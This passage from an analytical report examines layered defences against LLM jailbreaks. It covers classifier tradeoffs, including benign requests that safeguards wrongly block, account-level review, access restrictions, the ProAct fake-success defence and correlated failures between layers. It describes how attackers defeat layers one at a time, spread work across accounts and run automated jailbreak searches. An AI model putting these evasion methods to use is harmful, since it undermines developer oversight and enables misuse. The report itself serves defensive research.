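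This protection also interrupts ordinary users. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times as much potentially harmful activity as those of earlier models, but acknowledges that they obstruct harmless work too. Users can retry a blocked prompt on a less capable model. OpenAI warned that Astra's checks might pause or stop long-running tasks and work that doesn't seem related to cybersecurity, but it didn't say how often they do so by mistake.

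Extra layers can also let a developer make the model itself refuse less often. On difficult biology tests, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 1.1% of benign requests, compared with 8.3% for GPT-5.5. It responded safely to 94.3% of severe requests, slightly below GPT-5.5's 95.8%. That may be worthwhile if the classifiers catch the additional unsafe responses.

### Reviewing accounts across conversations

In an example from the Frontier Model Forum, a user sends many queries within an hour about increasingly specific ways to exploit software. Each query might pass a filter, but together they look like preparation for an attack. Reviewing an account's requests together can work against an unfamiliar jailbreak because the review is based on what the user is trying to do over time.

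OpenAI assesses accounts using a variety of such signals. An account that crosses a threshold may get a closer automated review, and sometimes a human one. OpenAI can then monitor the account more closely, block more of its requests or ban it. Business customers can attach an identifier to each of their users, so that OpenAI can act against one person without cutting off the whole business. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as high-risk. Fewer people face extra refusals this way than if the model applied a wide safety margin to everyone.

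There is little published evidence that this stops jailbreaks. The Astra system card reports tests of a safeguard that combines signals from several conversations, but those tests cover self-harm and violence. Attackers can also spread their work across accounts, which hides the pattern. Reviewing more conversations to find the pattern would reduce privacy and could flag harmless researchers. OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" and expects it to catch some valuable defensive work.

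### Restricting the riskiest capabilities

Access rules depend on who the user is, regardless of how the prompt is worded. OpenAI runs programmes that give vetted security professionals and biology organisations help that it blocks for everyone else. It still monitors members and denies them the most dangerous kinds of help. For Astra, the company initially limited advanced cybersecurity work to a small group of testers.

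How well this protects against jailbreaks depends on whether outsiders can use the same model as vetted users. If the public version differs only in having stricter blocking, a universal jailbreak could give an outsider everything the vetted users get.

Keeping a separate model private can avoid the problem only if the public model lacks the dangerous ability. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* reports that the specialised model GPT-5.6-Cyber scored lower than the general model GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of finding and reporting software flaws. OpenAI attributes the lower score to shorter and less detailed reports. Even so, the result suggests that keeping the specialised model private would withhold little, because the general model has much of the same ability behind its safeguards.

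Restrictions work best when the developer withholds the capable model itself, but this also harms legitimate users the most. Small organisations may lack the staff to meet strict vetting requirements, and so lose tools they could have used to defend themselves. Vetting can also fail, because people can forge credentials, change employers or misuse a legitimate position.

### Misleading an automated search

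A refusal is useful to a program that searches for jailbreaks, because the program can learn from it and improve the next attempt. Zhao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Defense Against LLM Jailbreak*, propose returning a fake success instead. Their system, ProAct, has three steps:

1. A judge model checks whether the main model refused the request.
2. If it did, a second model writes a reply that looks like the forbidden answer but contains nothing harmful. It works from a short summary of the request, which makes it less likely to produce real instructions.
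3. A third model judges whether the reply is convincing and, if not, explains what to improve.

An attack program that accepts the fake response stops searching, so ProAct may need to catch the attack only once, perhaps during an early and clumsy attempt, rather than every time as an ordinary filter must.

Zhao and colleagues tested ProAct on six models, with four automated attack methods and four sets of harmful requests. ProAct increased the number of combinations with attack success rates below 5% from 18 to 48, out of 96. The largest drop in success rate was from 94% to zero. The table shows average attack success rates for the two strongest methods on GPT-4.1-mini, one of the six models.

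| Defence | Method that rewrites single messages | Method that plans whole conversations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 91% |
| ProAct | 35% | 30% |
| Filter on answers | 46% | 15% |
| Filter and ProAct together | 37% | 0.8% |

The combination stopped nearly all the conversation attacks, but it did no better than ProAct alone against rewritten single messages. ProAct also helped some models much less. In one test on Llama 3 8B, it reduced the success rate of the conversation attacks only from 79% to 69%.

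The experiments probably favoured the defence, because GPT-4.1-mini judged both whether ProAct's fakes were convincing and, for the attackers, whether an attack had succeeded. A fake that passed the first check was therefore likely to pass the second. In a separate test, the fakes convinced GPT-5 89% of the time, which is some evidence that they can deceive other judges. The success rates are also hard to interpret, because Zhao and colleagues took them from the reports of attack programs that ProAct is designed to mislead, and their main text doesn't explain how they excluded the fake successes.

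A person who tried to use a fake answer would soon notice it was worthless, and an attacker who knew about ProAct could keep searching after an apparent success. ProAct is therefore most useful against unattended programs whose owners don't expect it.

ProAct did not reduce scores on a test of how well models follow instructions. That test probably includes few requests that a model would refuse, so it is weak evidence about the main risk to ordinary users, which is that a harmless question could get a convincing fake answer. Users normally know when a model has wrongly refused to answer, but someone asking about a medicine or a laboratory accident might not realize that ProAct's answer was fake. A developer would need a very low false positive rate before using ProAct on such subjects.

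### Layers that fail together

The main objection to relying on several layers of safeguards is that they can share weaknesses. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026) found that attackers can defeat layered safeguards one layer at a time.

OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 suggest that some of its checks miss the same cases. The company reports how much high-risk activity its monitoring system flags from the prompt, from the model's answer, and overall. If "overall" counts cases that either check flags, which seems likely but isn't stated, the figures can be compared with what two independent checks would flag.

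| Subject | Prompt check misses | Answer check misses | Both would miss if independent | Whole system misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 12.3% | 10.3% | 1.3% | 5.2% |
| Cybersecurity | 25.1% | 20.2% | 5.1% | 19.4% |

For two checks with miss rates *m*₁ and *m*₂, the share that both miss is

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

where ρ is the correlation between their mistakes. It is zero if the checks fail independently and 1 if they always fail together and have equal miss rates. On OpenAI's figures, ρ is about 0.39 in biology and 0.82 in cybersecurity. In cybersecurity, the prompt check therefore caught almost nothing that the answer check would have missed. OpenAI chose difficult cases for this test, so the overlap may be smaller in ordinary misuse, but an attacker will look for difficult cases too.

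Developers can try to make the layers fail differently. OpenAI trains GPT-5.6 itself to refuse dangerous biology requests, separately from its classifiers, "to decorrelate our safeguards". It doesn't report how far the mistakes of the model and the classifiers overlap, so the effect is unknown. The evidence is better for pairing a probe with an external classifier, as Cunningham and colleagues did. The pair's mistakes were more independent of each other than those of two external classifiers. A probe and a small external classifier also stopped more attacks than a set of external classifiers that needed more compute, when every system was set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat queries.

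Training the layers separately cannot remove a weakness that comes from the policy they share. If the developer's rules allow code repair, every layer that follows them will tend to pass a malicious request that looks like code repair, even if the layers work differently. Reviewing accounts or restricting access may help more, because they use information that isn't in the request.

A developer can also hide which layer blocked a request. Suppose an attack must get past three layers, and only one of 100 possible disguises works on each. If the system shows which layer stopped each attempt, the attacker can solve the layers one at a time, in at most 300 tries. If it shows only that the attempt failed, the attacker may have to try all one million (100³) combinations. Real disguises interfere with one another, and some work on several layers at once, so the gap could be much smaller in practice.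 Hiding the layer also makes it harder for honest users to rephrase a harmless request that was blocked, and makes their complaints about mistakes less informative.

### What generated attacks contribute

Some of these measures would help even if a developer had predicted no new attacks, but how well the others work depends on the quality of the attacks used to build and test them.

| Measure | Value against an attack nobody predicted | Use of attack synthesis |
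|---|---|---|
| Classifiers on activations and answers | Good if the harmful content remains recognisable | Supplies training examples, helps set thresholds and tests disguised answers |
| Review across conversations | Good if the attacker's project leaves a suspicious pattern | Single prompts add little, but simulated attacks over many sessions and accounts would help |
| Withholding a model from unvetted users | High unless the attacker passes vetting or steals an account or the weights | Not needed, since the developer has to test vetting and security instead |
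| Stricter blocking for the public on a shared model | Depends on the classifiers that do the blocking | As important as it is for those classifiers |
| Misleading replies | Only after the model or a filter has caught at least one attempt | Supplies attacking programs to test whether they accept the fakes |

Developers also need generated attacks to check whether the chain-of-steps argument holds for their own system. They have to run each jailbreak through whole tasks, as OpenAI did with CyberGym, because the two systems in the earlier example would get identical scores if tested only on separate requests. They also have to record whether a request is more likely than usual to get through after several others have succeeded. If it is, multiplying the pass rates for single requests will make long attacks look much harder than they are.
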